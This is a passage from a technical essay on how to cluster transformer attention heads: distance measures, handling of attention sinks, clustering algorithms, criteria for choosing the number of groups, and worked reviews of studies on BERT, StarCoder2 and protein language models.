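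Dropping the sink also assumes that it carries no useful information. *BOS Summary* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, cites work that treats the sink as a no-op, but also an analysis in which it holds structured, global information that affects the output. In a model where the sink holds such information, the dropped column would be part of what the head does.

Another option is to take logarithms of the weights before comparing them. A weight of 0.9 is nine times as large as a weight of 0.1, but they are only 0.95 apart on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so the sink no longer dominates. The smallest weights dominate instead, as they can in the Aitchison distance. For example, the distributions (0.9, 0.099, 0.001) and (0.9, 0.09999, 0.00001) differ in about a thousandth of their attention, but the straight-line distance between their logarithms is 2.0. The first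 distribution is only 0.63 from (0.6, 0.399, 0.001) by the same measure, although 30% of the attention is placed differently. The result also depends heavily on the small value that replaces zeros.

A researcher can also compare heads only on the tokens where they are active, which suits specialised heads like 8-10. If two heads attend only to the same delimiter on 98% of tokens and to entirely different tokens on the rest, this raises their average divergence from 0.02 to 1. The method requires a cut-off for what counts as active. When measuring how broadly heads attend, the GPT-2 study excluded tokens that gave more than 90% of their attention to the first token.

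When comparing two heads, the rule should keep every token on which at least one of them is active. Leaving out tokens on which only one is active hides the clearest differences, since a head that works only on nouns and one that works only on verbs would have no tokens left to compare. Each pair still uses a different set of tokens, and some sets may be very small. Two heads that are idle on every token have no defined distance, so such heads need their own group before clustering starts.

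The last remedy multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector being copied. Kobayashi and colleagues did not compute distances between heads, but dividing each of these products by its row's total gives a distribution that can be compared using the JS divergence. The next table does this for the two earlier pairs of heads, assuming that the vector copied from the sink is one twentieth as long as the others. It replaces zeros with one millionth so that the logarithms are defined.

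| Treatment | (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None (JS, bits) | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Drop the sink and rescale (JS, bits) | 1 | 0 |
| Weight by value length (JS, bits) | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Distance between logarithms (no upper limit) | 7.07 | 0.74 |

Without treatment, the heads that copy from different tokens are closer together than the heads that copy from the same token. All three treatments in the table reverse this order. Value weighting is the least extreme because it reduces the sink in proportion to how little the head takes from it. It also doesn't require deciding which tokens are sinks. A sink with a large value keeps its influence.

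Value weighting also has drawbacks. The length of a vector doesn't show its direction, so two heads can copy vectors of equal length that push the model towards opposite predictions. Rescaling each row again removes information about how much the head adds in total. Without rescaling, however, heads in different layers are hard to compare, because the typical length of the values varies with depth. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that in Llama-3.2-3B the same length can be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in a late one. Value weighting also makes the comparison depend on the value and output matrices as well as on where the heads attend. A researcher who wants heads to share attention maps while each keeps its own values needs the unweighted maps.

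### Idle on the sample or idle everywhere

None of these corrections can reveal what a head does on text that isn't in the sample. For example, Guo and colleagues report that head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B attends mostly to the start token on Wikipedia text but not on code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code but hardly affected its predictions on Wikipedia. In a distance matrix based on Wikipedia, this head would be close to the sink heads, and deleting it for that reason would damage the model's ability to work with code. The researchers found similar switching in many other heads, though the conditions for it were often harder to describe.

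However, a head that is idle on all the text a model will ever process is redundant in practice, even if it would be active on other input. Some heads may be close to this. Sok and colleagues found that the highest-scoring sink heads kept most of their focus on the first token as texts grew longer. They also observed that heads tended to keep the same pattern when the input changed, but they inferred this from looking at attention maps and say it needs more rigorous testing.

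These findings are compatible, since some heads may switch between idle and active depending on the subject of the text, while others never do. To tell them apart, we need samples from several domains, such as prose, code and maths. A head's lowest sink share across these domains is more informative than its average. For example, a head with shares of 95%, 95% and 40% averages 77%, which looks fairly idle, but it is clearly active in the third domain.

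Even a varied sample can miss a head's rare function. If the function is needed once in a million tokens, a thousand segments of 128 tokens will probably not include a case. A head that attends mostly to the first token or delimiters in every sampled text may therefore do something else on other texts, because the sample shows only that nothing in it made the head active. That risk may be acceptable to a company that runs the model on one narrow task, but it matters to a researcher who wants to describe what the model can do.

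## Clustering algorithms and the number of groups

A distance matrix has no boundaries in it. An algorithm has to draw them, and different algorithms can divide the same heads differently. Take four heads with these distances:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| **B** | 0.10 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| **C** | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.14 |
| **D** | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0 |

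The heads lie almost on a straight line, with gaps of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 between neighbours, so there is no obvious place to divide them.

### Hierarchical clustering

Hierarchical clustering starts with each head in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Once groups have several members, the analyst needs a rule for the distance between them. Single linkage uses the smallest distance between a head in one group and a head in the other, complete linkage uses the largest, and average linkage uses the mean of all these distances.

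All three rules begin by merging A and B at 0.10. Under single linkage, C joins them at 0.12, its distance from B, and D follows at 0.14, its distance from C. Under average linkage, C is 0.16 from the pair (the mean of its distances from A and B, 0.20 and 0.12) but only 0.14 from D, so C and D merge instead, leaving two pairs 0.225 apart. Complete linkage forms the same pairs, but the distance between them is 0.33.

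The merges form a tree, or dendrogram, and cutting it at a chosen height gives the groups. At a height of 0.15, single linkage puts all four heads in one group, while average and complete linkage give two pairs. Keeping one head per group would therefore leave one head under single linkage and two under the other rules.

Single linkage puts A and D together although they are 0.33 apart, more than twice the height of the cut. This chaining is a risk with attention heads because intermediate heads can connect a broad head to a delimiter-focused one. Complete linkage guarantees that no two heads in a group are further apart than the cut, which suits a search for interchangeable maps. However, it can separate close neighbours, such as B and C, which end up in different groups although they are closer than C and D.

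### Why k-means needs coordinates

The k-means algorithm represents the data by $k$ centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, gives the quantity that this procedure tries to minimise:

$$SSE = \sum_{x} \min_{c} \lVert x - c \rVert^2$$

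Here $x$ runs over the points and $c$ over the centres. The centres are the obstacle to working from a distance matrix, because the average of two points A and B is a new point, and the matrix does not contain its distances to other points C and D.

Software may not catch the mistake, because it can treat each row of a distance matrix as a list of coordinates. It then groups heads that have similar distances to all the other heads, rather than heads that are close to one another.

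One solution is to use the attention weights themselves as coordinates, so that k-means compares heads by straight-line distance instead of JS divergence. *CHAI* (Agarwal, Acun and colleagues, 2024) does this to find heads that can share attention maps.

Another option is to compute coordinates from the distance matrix by multidimensional scaling, with as many dimensions as necessary instead of two. This is exact for the JS divergence if one averages the divergences over tokens and then takes the square root. The results are then ordinary straight-line distances, and 144 heads need at most 143 dimensions. Averaging JS distances over tokens does not guarantee this.

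### K-medoids, spectral clustering and HDBSCAN

K-medoids works directly on a distance matrix because each centre must be one of the heads. It picks the $k$ heads, called medoids, that minimise the total distance from every head to its nearest medoid. With two groups, the best medoids in the example are B and D. A and C join B, and D is left on its own, for a total distance of 0.22. The two pairs would give 0.24. K-medoids is useful for sharing attention maps because each medoid is a real head that can stand in for its group.

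Spectral clustering, which some researchers use to choose heads for pruning, turns distances into similarities, for instance with

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Spectral clustering treats the heads as a network and looks for a division that cuts as little similarity as possible, relative to the total similarity of the heads on each side. Checking every division is impractical when there are many heads, so the algorithm computes eigenvectors of a matrix built from the similarities, uses them as coordinates, and usually runs k-means on those. In the example with $\sigma = 0.1$, the relative cut is 0.83 for dividing the heads into the two pairs and 1.15 for separating D, so the pairs are the better division by this criterion. The scale $\sigma$ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance, and changing it can change the groups.

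HDBSCAN finds dense regions separated by sparser ones. It first increases the distances around isolated heads, so that they are less likely to link separate groups, and then builds a single-linkage tree. A split in the tree counts only if both sides have a minimum number of heads, which the analyst chooses instead of the number of groups. The algorithm keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of densities and labels the remaining heads as noise.

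| Method | Groups in the example |
|---|---|
| Single linkage, cut at 0.15 | ABCD |
| Average or complete linkage, cut at 0.15 | AB and CD |
| K-medoids, two groups | ABC and D |
| Spectral criterion, two groups | AB and CD |
| HDBSCAN, at least two heads per group | No division |

HDBSCAN finds no division because the heads separate from the chain one at a time. Under common default settings, it would label all four heads as noise.

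These methods place every head in exactly one group, except for heads that HDBSCAN labels as noise. This doesn't suit heads with mixed behaviour. Katzy and colleagues point to an attention map in StarCoder2 with both vertical lines and high attention around the diagonal, which suggests that some heads do several things.

### Elbows and silhouettes

An elbow plot shows the k-means error for each number of groups. The error falls as the number rises, and the analyst looks for the bend after which more groups reduce it only slightly. Agarwal and colleagues drew this plot for each layer of LLaMA-7B, using 1,024 samples of web text, and chose the number of groups at which the error levelled off.

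An elbow plot can appear to bend even when the data has no groups. If many heads were spread evenly along a line, dividing them into $k$ equal segments would reduce the error to $1/k^2$ of its one-group value. One to five groups would give 100%, 25%, 11%, 6% and 4%, a curve that seems to bend at two or three. Schubert shows that elbow plots look much alike for clustered data, uniform data and a single normal distribution. He adds that the axes have no common scale, so stretching the plot can move the apparent bend.

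The silhouette score compares each head's average distance to its own group, $a(i)$, with its average distance to the nearest other group, $b(i)$:

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i), b(i)\}}$$

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1, and a head alone in its group scores 0. In the example, C is 0.14 from D and on average 0.16 from A and B, so it scores only 0.13 when the heads are grouped into pairs. The average over the four heads is 0.43 for the two pairs and 0.25 for the k-medoids grouping, so the pairs are the better grouping by this measure.

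The silhouette score needs at least two groups, so it can't be used to show that the best number is one. It can also be high when there is no gap between groups. If many heads are spread evenly along a line and split in the middle, the average score is about 0.63. In Schubert's tests, selecting the number of groups by silhouette score gave four for uniform data and three for a single normal distribution.

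For hierarchical clustering, *An Overview on Clustering Methods* (2012) describes another criterion, the range of cut heights that yields a given number of groups. In its example, cuts from 0.14 to 0.225 give two groups under average linkage, as do cuts from 0.14 to 0.33 under complete linkage, but only cuts from 0.12 to 0.14 do so under single linkage. A long range can therefore result from the linkage rule as well as from a gap in the data.

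### Why a stable partition can cut a continuum

To test whether the groups are stable, a researcher draws new samples of texts, recomputes the distance matrix and clusters the heads again. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the partitions agree. Poor agreement is a good reason to distrust the groups, though even stable groups may not be separated by gaps.

Guan and colleagues found that over 95% of BERT's heads clustered stably, which is compatible with both separate groups and a continuum. Suppose 100 heads lie at equal intervals along a line from 0 to 1, and the algorithm divides them in the middle. If sampling error shifts each head's position by about 0.01, only the few heads nearest to 0.5 will change groups. More than 90 will stay in the same group in every sample, although no gap separates the groups. With a thousand texts, the distances are precise, and almost any algorithm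 will cut a long, narrow continuum in nearly the same place each time.

Clustering again without some of the heads, rather than without some of the texts, tests whether the boundary between groups depends on a few heads. But heads spread evenly along a line, with no separate groups, would usually pass this test too.

### What t-SNE and UMAP pictures can suggest

Researchers often choose the number of groups by looking at a plot. Guan and colleagues, for example, chose four groups for k-means after viewing BERT-large's heads with t-SNE. Multidimensional scaling tries to preserve distances, whereas t-SNE mainly preserves neighbours. It converts the distances from each head into probabilities that the other heads are its neighbours, then arranges the heads as points on a plane so that their positions give similar probabilities. The perplexity setting controls roughly how many neighbours are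 counted for each head.

Distinct groups tend to appear in t-SNE plots. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) proves this under standard assumptions about well-separated clusters. This result may not hold for other data, and *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) presents many cases in which t-SNE failed to show clusters that were present.

Well-separated clusters in a t-SNE plot are also weak evidence of well-separated groups in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that adding the same constant to all squared distances leaves the set of possible t-SNE plots unchanged. Squared JS distances are JS divergences, so the same is true of adding a constant to all the divergences. Suppose that in one model the divergence is 0.01 between heads in the same group and 0.11 between heads in different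 groups, while in another model the values are 0.50 and 0.60. The silhouette score is 0.70 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, but t-SNE can produce the same plot for both.

Bergam and colleagues prove that a t-SNE plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0. They also found that t-SNE often places distant outliers inside the main groups, and that adding one point at the centre of high-dimensional data can make two clear clusters disappear from the plot.

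UMAP, like t-SNE, tries to keep neighbours together on a plane. Bergam and colleagues cite evidence from single-cell genetics that both methods often misrepresent neighbourhoods and clusters. A t-SNE or UMAP plot is useful for finding candidate groups, such as a small, isolated set of heads whose attention maps are worth examining. Checking whether those heads form a separate group requires the original distance matrix.

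### Three groups or two in ESM-C

The number of groups had a visible effect in a study of protein language models, which learn to fill in missing amino acids as BERT fills in missing words. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) examined how two such models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, recognise a segment that occurs twice in a protein with small differences. In ESM-C, 102 of the 648 heads consistently mattered for this task. The researchers described each head by features such as how consistently it attends at a fixed distance, rescaled the features to have equal spread, and ran k-means with two to ten groups.

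For ESM-C, the elbow method indicated three groups, while the silhouette score was highest for two and only slightly lower for three. The researchers chose three because clustering into two groups tended to merge heads that attend at a fixed distance with heads that favour particular amino acids. The final groups contained 62 fixed-distance heads, 28 amino-acid heads and 12 induction heads, which attend to the matching position in the other copy of the segment. For ESM-3, both criteria indicated three groups.

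This is a reasonable choice for describing the model, since merging two behaviours would hide a difference visible in the maps, but it doesn't establish that the heads form three natural groups. The researchers had already found the three behaviours by eye and designed several features to measure them, so the match between clusters and behaviours isn't independent confirmation. The boundaries also aren't sharp, since three of ESM-C's amino-acid heads focus unusually strongly when attending from the repeated segments, a trait most typical of induction heads.

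Pomerants and colleagues checked that the clusters were distinct by testing whether the average of each feature differed between them, and found significant differences for every feature. But they had used the same features to form the clusters. Schubert notes that such a test is invalid after k-means, because the algorithm has already chosen the groups to make their averages differ. For example, if we split 100 heads evenly spaced along one feature at the midpoint, a standard t-test comparing the halves gives a t-statistic of about 17, far above the usual thresholds for significance. A fair test would use features that were not used in the clustering.

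### A cut at 0.50 in the human-brain study

Pinier and colleagues set a distance threshold instead of a number of groups. They had compared the outputs of attention heads with electrical brain activity in people completing the same kind of abstract patterns. In each of 17 language models, they took the 20 heads that best matched the brain data. They clustered these heads' attention profiles by average linkage, using one minus the Pearson correlation as the distance, and cut the tree at 0.50.

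Under this rule, groups merge as long as the average distance between their members is below 0.50. The researchers warn that this doesn't guarantee a correlation of at least 0.50 between every pair in a group. Suppose heads A and B have a correlation of 0.90, and head C has a correlation of 0.60 with A and 0.42 with B. C's distances from A and B are 0.40 and 0.58, which average 0.49, so C joins the group, whereas complete linkage would have excluded it because its correlation with B is below 0.50.

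The same cut produced between 3 and 13 groups per model. The researchers compared the average profile of each model's three largest groups with the "novelty" and "repetition" profiles from Llama-3.1-70B. They found a novelty-like group in all 17 models and a repetition-like group in 13. The clustering did not use the Llama profiles, so these matches are better evidence of recurring behaviour than a single partition would be.

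Still, recurring profiles needn't be separate groups. Across the heads of Llama-3.1-70B, similarity to the novelty profile correlated at −0.83 with similarity to the repetition profile, as expected if the two were ends of a single scale with many heads in between. Selecting only 20 heads could also leave gaps that the remaining heads would fill.

### Clustering within a layer or across layers

Clustering within layers suits researchers who want heads to share attention maps during a single step of computation. BERT-base then has 66 pairs of heads to compare in each layer, or 792 in total, a small fraction of the pairs in the full matrix. In LLaMA-7B, Agarwal and colleagues found that early layers needed many groups and the last few layers very few, so using the same number for every layer would have merged dissimilar early heads or split similar late ones. Group sizes were also uneven, and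 in layer 18 one or two groups typically contained most of the heads.

The small number of heads in a layer makes the usual scores for choosing the number of clusters unreliable. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) clustered the eight heads in each layer of a small language model, using curves that track each head's complexity during training rather than attention maps. Four algorithms largely agreed, but the silhouette score and two similar measures didn't work well, and the researchers chose the number of groups by eye. The clusters mostly carried over to three retrained models, with a few heads assigned to the wrong type. Testing clusters on retrained models is more demanding than testing them on new texts with the same model.

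Clustering across layers is useful for describing the whole model, because a previous-token head in layer 2 can be grouped with one in layer 7. But heads at the same depth often attend mostly to the same delimiter, so the groups may mostly reflect depth. *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports both effects in image models. In a small model, nearly all heads of the last two layers formed one group, along with some heads from earlier layers. But membership depended on the image collection and the number of groups. In a larger model, one cluster contained only heads from the last three layers on one collection, but heads from throughout the network on another.

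A researcher can estimate the effect of depth by computing how often two heads in the same group come from the same or neighbouring layers, and comparing this rate with the rate in random groups of the same sizes. Another option is to check whether a head's closest match in another layer belongs to the same group.

### Testing for groups against a continuum

A null model shows what the clustering procedure would find if there were no groups. Heads with random attention weights make a poor null model because real heads share attention to delimiters, positional patterns and causal masking, so they would differ from random heads even if they formed a continuum. Shuffling the entries of the distance matrix also makes a poor null model, because it produces distances that no set of heads could have, such as A being close to B and B to C while A and C are far apart.

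A sound null model preserves the overall spread of the heads and removes only the gaps between them. One way to build it is as follows:

1. Compute coordinates for the heads from the distance matrix and keep the main directions of variation.
2. Simulate the same number of heads from a single normal distribution with the same average and the same spread in every direction.
3. Run the whole procedure on the simulated heads, including the choice of the number of groups, and record the silhouette score.
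4. Repeat this a thousand times and count how often the simulated score is at least as high as the real one.

If this happens in 300 of the 1,000 runs, the real score is no evidence of separate groups, however high it is. If it happens in only 2, a single normal cloud is an unlikely explanation. Each run has to repeat the choice of the number of groups, because picking the best of nine raises the score even on data without groups.

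If the clustering includes heads from several layers, the simulation should also give each layer its own average position. Otherwise, differences between layers could be mistaken for evidence of head families that span layers.

Heads that cluster more strongly than this null model predicts may still not form separate groups, because a curved or lopsided continuum also differs from a normal distribution. To check for a gap between two groups, a researcher can project the heads onto the line between the group centres and see whether few heads lie in the middle. The researcher also needs to cluster and project the simulated heads for comparison, because drawing the line after clustering can create an apparent gap where none exists.

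## Clustering heads by summary features of their attention maps

Comparing heads token by token uses every weight in every map, which means 16,384 weights per head for a 128-token text. It takes less computation to describe each head with a few numbers, called features, and cluster the heads by those. A feature might be the share of a head's attention that goes to delimiters or to nearby tokens. K-means can use the features directly as coordinates. But two heads that differ only in something the features leave out will end up in the same group.

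### Map shapes labelled by hand

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) visually inspected the attention maps of BERT-base, with and without fine-tuning, and found five recurring shapes.

| Shape | Where the tokens attend |
|---|---|
| Vertical | To the same few tokens, mainly [CLS] and [SEP] |
| Diagonal | To the previous or next token |
| Vertical and diagonal | A mixture of the two |
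| Block | Within their own sentence, when the input has two |
| Heterogeneous | To different places in each input, with no fixed structure |

They labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained a convolutional neural network, a type of image-recognition model, to assign the labels. It reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the labelled maps (F1 combines the rates of false and missed labels, and 1 is perfect). The paper does not say whether any of these maps were held out from training.

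The researchers then applied the network to up to 1,000 examples from each of seven GLUE tasks. They were most interested in the heterogeneous maps, because attention that follows grammar or meaning should change with the sentence. These made up 32% of the maps on MRPC and 61% on QQP, although both tasks ask whether two texts mean the same. The researchers had fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task, so the fine-tuning or the texts could have caused the difference. Either way, some heads must have produced different shapes on different tasks, which is possible because a head produces a separate map for each input and the network labels each map.

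Later work found that the shape of a map can be a poor guide to what the head contributes. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) observed the same five shapes, but it also traced each head's output back to the original input, because a token's vector already contains information from other tokens by the middle layers. The vertical and diagonal patterns then faded, and those heads came to resemble heterogeneous ones. Block patterns remained visible only in the first few layers. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) repeated the classification after removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on a head's output, and found fewer vertical maps and more block and diagonal ones.

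### Twenty-one numbers per head

Guan and colleagues wanted a method that needs no human labels. They described each head by 21 features. Four give the share of attention that goes to [CLS], [SEP], commas and full stops, and one gives the share that tokens give to themselves. The other 16 sort the remaining attention by distance. For a text of $L$ tokens, each covers a window of $L/16$ distances:

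$$F(i) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{s=1}^{L} \; \sum_{t = iL/16}^{(i+1)L/16} \text{Attention}(s, s \pm t)$$

Here $s$ is the attending token and $t$ is the distance to the token it attends to. The windows exclude attention to the four special tokens, so the 21 numbers sum to 1. For example, a head that gives 70% of its attention to [SEP], 20% to the previous token and 10% to the current one scores 0.7 for [SEP], 0.2 for the nearest window, 0.1 for itself and 0 for the rest.

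The $\pm$ means the windows count tokens before and after the attending token together. A previous-token head and a next-token head therefore get the same description, although they never attend to the same token and their JS divergence is 1 bit. The windows also widen as the text gets longer. A distance of 22 tokens falls in the third window of a 160-token text but in the first window of a 384-token text, so a head that always attends 22 tokens away gets a different description in each.

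The researchers averaged the features for each of BERT-large's 384 heads over 1,000 random samples from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They then used k-means to sort the heads into four groups.

| Family | Share of heads | Number of heads | Main targets of attention | Main location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 26.04% | 100 | Distant tokens | Early layers |
| Diagonal | 26.56% | 102 | Nearby tokens, some special tokens | Almost all layers |
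| Dense and vertical | 34.11% | 131 | Distant and special tokens | Middle layers |
| Vertical | 13.28% | 51 | Special tokens | Higher layers |

The paper gives the diagonal family's share as 25.56%, which is probably a misprint for 26.56%. The printed figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of heads, and it makes the four shares add up to only 99%. With 26.56%, the head counts add up to 384.

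Dense, diagonal and vertical heads correspond to the broad, positional and delimiter-focused heads of earlier sections. The largest family is a mixture of the dense and vertical types. It may be a distinct family, or k-means may have split a continuum from dense to vertical heads into three clusters.

To test stability, Guan and colleagues repeated the clustering ten times, each time fitting the clusters on a random half of the data and then assigning all the heads to them. In the pre-trained model, 95.98% of heads landed in the same family every time. The figures for versions fine-tuned on SQuAD, MRPC and MNLI were 96.26%, 95.98% and 94.37%. A different algorithm, which models each group as a normal distribution, gave similar families.

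However, the researchers also report that three or five groups were stable, so the high stability is not evidence for choosing four. They preferred four because people could tell the patterns apart with four groups but not with three or five.

Many heads stayed in the same family after fine-tuning, and most changes occurred in the highest layers. In those layers, the pre-trained and SQuAD models had more dense-and-vertical heads than the MRPC and MNLI models. Guan and colleagues point out that the MRPC and MNLI models base their answer on the final [CLS] vector alone, whereas the pre-trained and SQuAD models use the vectors of all tokens.

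### Removing one family at a time

Next, the researchers disabled each family in turn, without retraining the model, and measured accuracy on SQuAD. They disabled the heads in two ways. Pruning sets a head's attention weights to zero, so the head outputs nothing. Substitution replaces the weights with $1/L$, so the head outputs a plain average of all the values.

| Family disabled | Number of heads | Accuracy after pruning | Accuracy after substitution |
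|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.85 | 82.85 |
| Dense | 100 | 79.92 | 74.68 |
| Diagonal | 102 | 4.59 | 1.27 |
| Dense and vertical | 131 | 73.33 | 9.13 |
| Vertical | 51 | 81.42 | 53.17 |

Guan and colleagues conclude that diagonal heads are vital and vertical heads insignificant. But the families differ in size, so the rows of the table differ in both the kind and the number of heads removed. The vertical family has half as many heads as the diagonal one, which could partly explain why removing it has a small effect. Size can't explain the contrast between dense and diagonal heads, since those two families are almost the same size.

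Depth is also a confounder, because dense heads are mostly in early layers and vertical heads in later ones. A fair control would remove random sets of heads matched for size and spread over layers, but the paper reports no such test. The collapse to 4.59% also doesn't show that every diagonal head matters. If only ten of the 102 were essential, removing all 102 would have the same result.

Losing one head can be harmless or even helpful. Kovaleva and colleagues replaced the attention of single heads in BERT-base with uniform attention and found that, on every task, disabling some heads improved the results. The largest gain was 1.2 percentage points, on MRPC. They took this, together with the repeated shapes, as evidence that BERT has more heads than it needs. This reasoning doesn't extend to whole families of heads. Diagonal maps are among the most often repeated, but the BERT-large results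 show that the model needs at least some of them.

Removing two families together can lower performance by more than the sum of their separate effects. Pruning the vertical heads lowers it by 1.4 points and pruning the dense-and-vertical heads lowers it by 9.5, but pruning both lowers it by 26. Each family apparently makes up for part of the loss of the other.

Substituting uniform attention did more damage than pruning in every family. This is easy to explain for vertical heads, because a head that attends to [SEP] copies little, whereas uniform attention makes it copy from every word. The result for dense heads is more surprising. If their attention were spread evenly, the substitution would change nothing, yet accuracy fell by 8 points, compared with 3 for pruning. Guan and colleagues nevertheless call the attention values of dense heads trivial.

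One possible explanation is that some dense heads attend sharply to a single distant token whose position varies. Averaging either their features or their attention maps makes these heads look broad.

The researchers also blocked attention within sentences or between them. Accuracy fell to about 17% when diagonal heads could no longer attend within a sentence, but stayed at 82% when they could no longer attend to other sentences. The model still reached 76% when only the dense-and-vertical heads could attend to other sentences, compared with 10% when only the diagonal heads could. Diagonal heads seem to supply local information, while dense-and-vertical heads seem to supply most of the information from other sentences.

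### Heads with more than one pattern

If features are averaged over a head's attention maps, a head that alternates between purely diagonal and purely vertical maps falls into the mixed family, even though no single map combines the two patterns.

Katzy and colleagues avoided this problem by clustering the individual attention maps of StarCoder2, the code models they also tested with random tokens. They used a neural network to learn the features instead of choosing them by hand. The procedure had four steps.

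1. They ran the 3B, 7B and 15B versions of StarCoder2 on Java code, 256 tokens at a time, and treated each map as a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. They took logarithms of the weights so that a few tokens with very high attention would not dominate.
2. They trained a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in the hidden parts of a picture. It divided each map into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, hid half of them and reconstructed them from the rest. Training used 72 million maps.
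3. They used the trained network to turn each map into 512 numbers. For each head, they did this for about 110,000 maps from 11 tasks, such as completing a variable name or closing a bracket.
4. For each head separately, they reduced the 512 numbers to 8 with UMAP and clustered the maps with HDBSCAN.

They worked head by head because clustering all of a model's maps together, up to 211 million, would have taken too much computation. As a result, the clusters show which patterns one head produces, not which heads are alike. Cluster 2 of one head does not correspond to cluster 2 of another. Grouping the heads themselves would require a common set of patterns for the whole model, so that one could compare how often each head produces each pattern.

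Maps in the same cluster could have their diagonal lines in different places, so the clusters capture the general shape of a map rather than exact positions. In the 3B model, most heads produced maps from only a few clusters. In the 7B model, many heads produced maps from a wide variety of clusters, especially in later layers. The 15B model also had such heads, but fewer than the 7B model.

The number of clusters may overstate the variety of attention patterns. Katzy and colleagues found that similar square patterns of different sizes ended up in separate clusters, which they regard as a limitation of masked autoencoders. One of the 11 tasks consisted of random tokens, so a head could gain a cluster merely by reacting differently to meaningless input. But the researchers looked only at texts of 256 tokens, and longer texts might reveal more patterns.

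A further test suggests that heads do change their patterns from one input to another. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether StarCoder2 had completed the code correctly, using only the cluster that each head's map fell into. Half of the completions were correct, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task. If every head always produced the same pattern, the cluster labels would be identical for every completion and could not help predict which ones were correct.

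Heads can also mix behaviours within one text. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured where the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend in passages from four novels. He distinguished twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token, to tokens 17 to 64 back, or to an earlier occurrence of the same word. Excluding attention sinks, the median head gave only 23% of its attention to its most frequent operation. By his criterion, 1,005 heads were diffuse and only one was nearly pure.

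However, when Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads were almost purely local. Whether a head looks specialised therefore depends partly on how broad the categories are. His figures are averages over 102,400 tokens, so they don't show whether a head combines several operations on one token or switches between them from token to token.

Pande and colleagues allow a head of BERT-base to have several roles. For each role, they define the set of tokens that the head should attend to, and compute

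$$\beta = \frac{\text{average attention per token in the set}}{\text{average attention per token in the text}}$$

If the five tokens within a distance of two receive 60% of the attention in a 100-token text, the score is 0.12/0.01, or 12. A head has the role if a statistical test shows that its mean score across texts exceeds a threshold. The test matters because a few texts with very high scores can raise the mean. One head had a mean above a threshold of 3 but failed the test. Each role has its own test, so a head can pass for both a local role and a grammatical one.

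Methods for speeding up models also differ on whether to fix each head's pattern in advance. *MInference 1.0* (2024) assigns each head one of three shapes beforehand and works out only the details for each input. It reports processing million-token prompts up to ten times faster, so a single shape per head can be good enough for speeding up a model. FlexPrefill chooses each head's pattern while the model processes the prompt. According to *FAST-Prefill* (2026), it uses a pattern tailored to the current query if a divergence measure stays below a threshold, and otherwise a standard pattern of vertical and diagonal lines.

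### What features leave out

For example, two heads might process the sentence "The dog that chased the cat yesterday barked at me". Head A always attends to the word three places back, while head B attends to a noun or verb linked to the current word by grammar or meaning. The table shows four of the attending words, with distances in brackets.

| Attending word | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
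| chased | The (3) | dog (2) |
| cat | that (3) | chased (2) |
| barked | the (3) | dog (6) |
| me | yesterday (3) | barked (2) |

Both heads have an average distance of 3. If the sentence is part of a 160-token text, all these distances also fall in the nearest of Guan and colleagues' windows, so both heads have the same 21 features on these words. The features therefore put them in the same family, even though the heads never attend to the same word and their JS divergence is 1 bit, the maximum, on every row.

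A feature for how much the distances vary would distinguish them, since head A's never do. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* uses a related measure for GPT-2, called attention variability:

$$V = \frac{\sum_{x,i,j} |\alpha_{ij}(x) - \bar{\alpha}_{ij}|}{2 \sum_{x,i,j} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}(x)$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$ in text $x$, and $\bar{\alpha}_{ij}$ is its average over all texts. The measure is 0 if a head's attention depends only on position, and higher if it also depends on the words.

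A head with low variability can still attend to grammatically related words. The most positional head in GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4, has a variability of only 0.004 and attends to the previous token. Yet 42% of its attention links grammatically related words, more than for any other head, because neighbouring words in English are often related. Kovaleva and colleagues found the same overlap in BERT. When they searched for heads that link verbs to subjects or pronouns to nouns, the candidates had diagonal maps. They suggest studying languages with freer word order, where position and grammar coincide less often.

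*Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* reduces each map to a single number, its highest attention score before the softmax. It correlates these scores across 50,000 images for the 72 heads of a small image model and clusters the heads by the correlations. Two heads are close if their scores rise and fall on the same images, even if they attend to different parts of them. Entropy is also risky as a single feature. Papamichalis and Ruane show that it mixes the sink's share with the spread of the remaining attention and can reverse the order of two heads.

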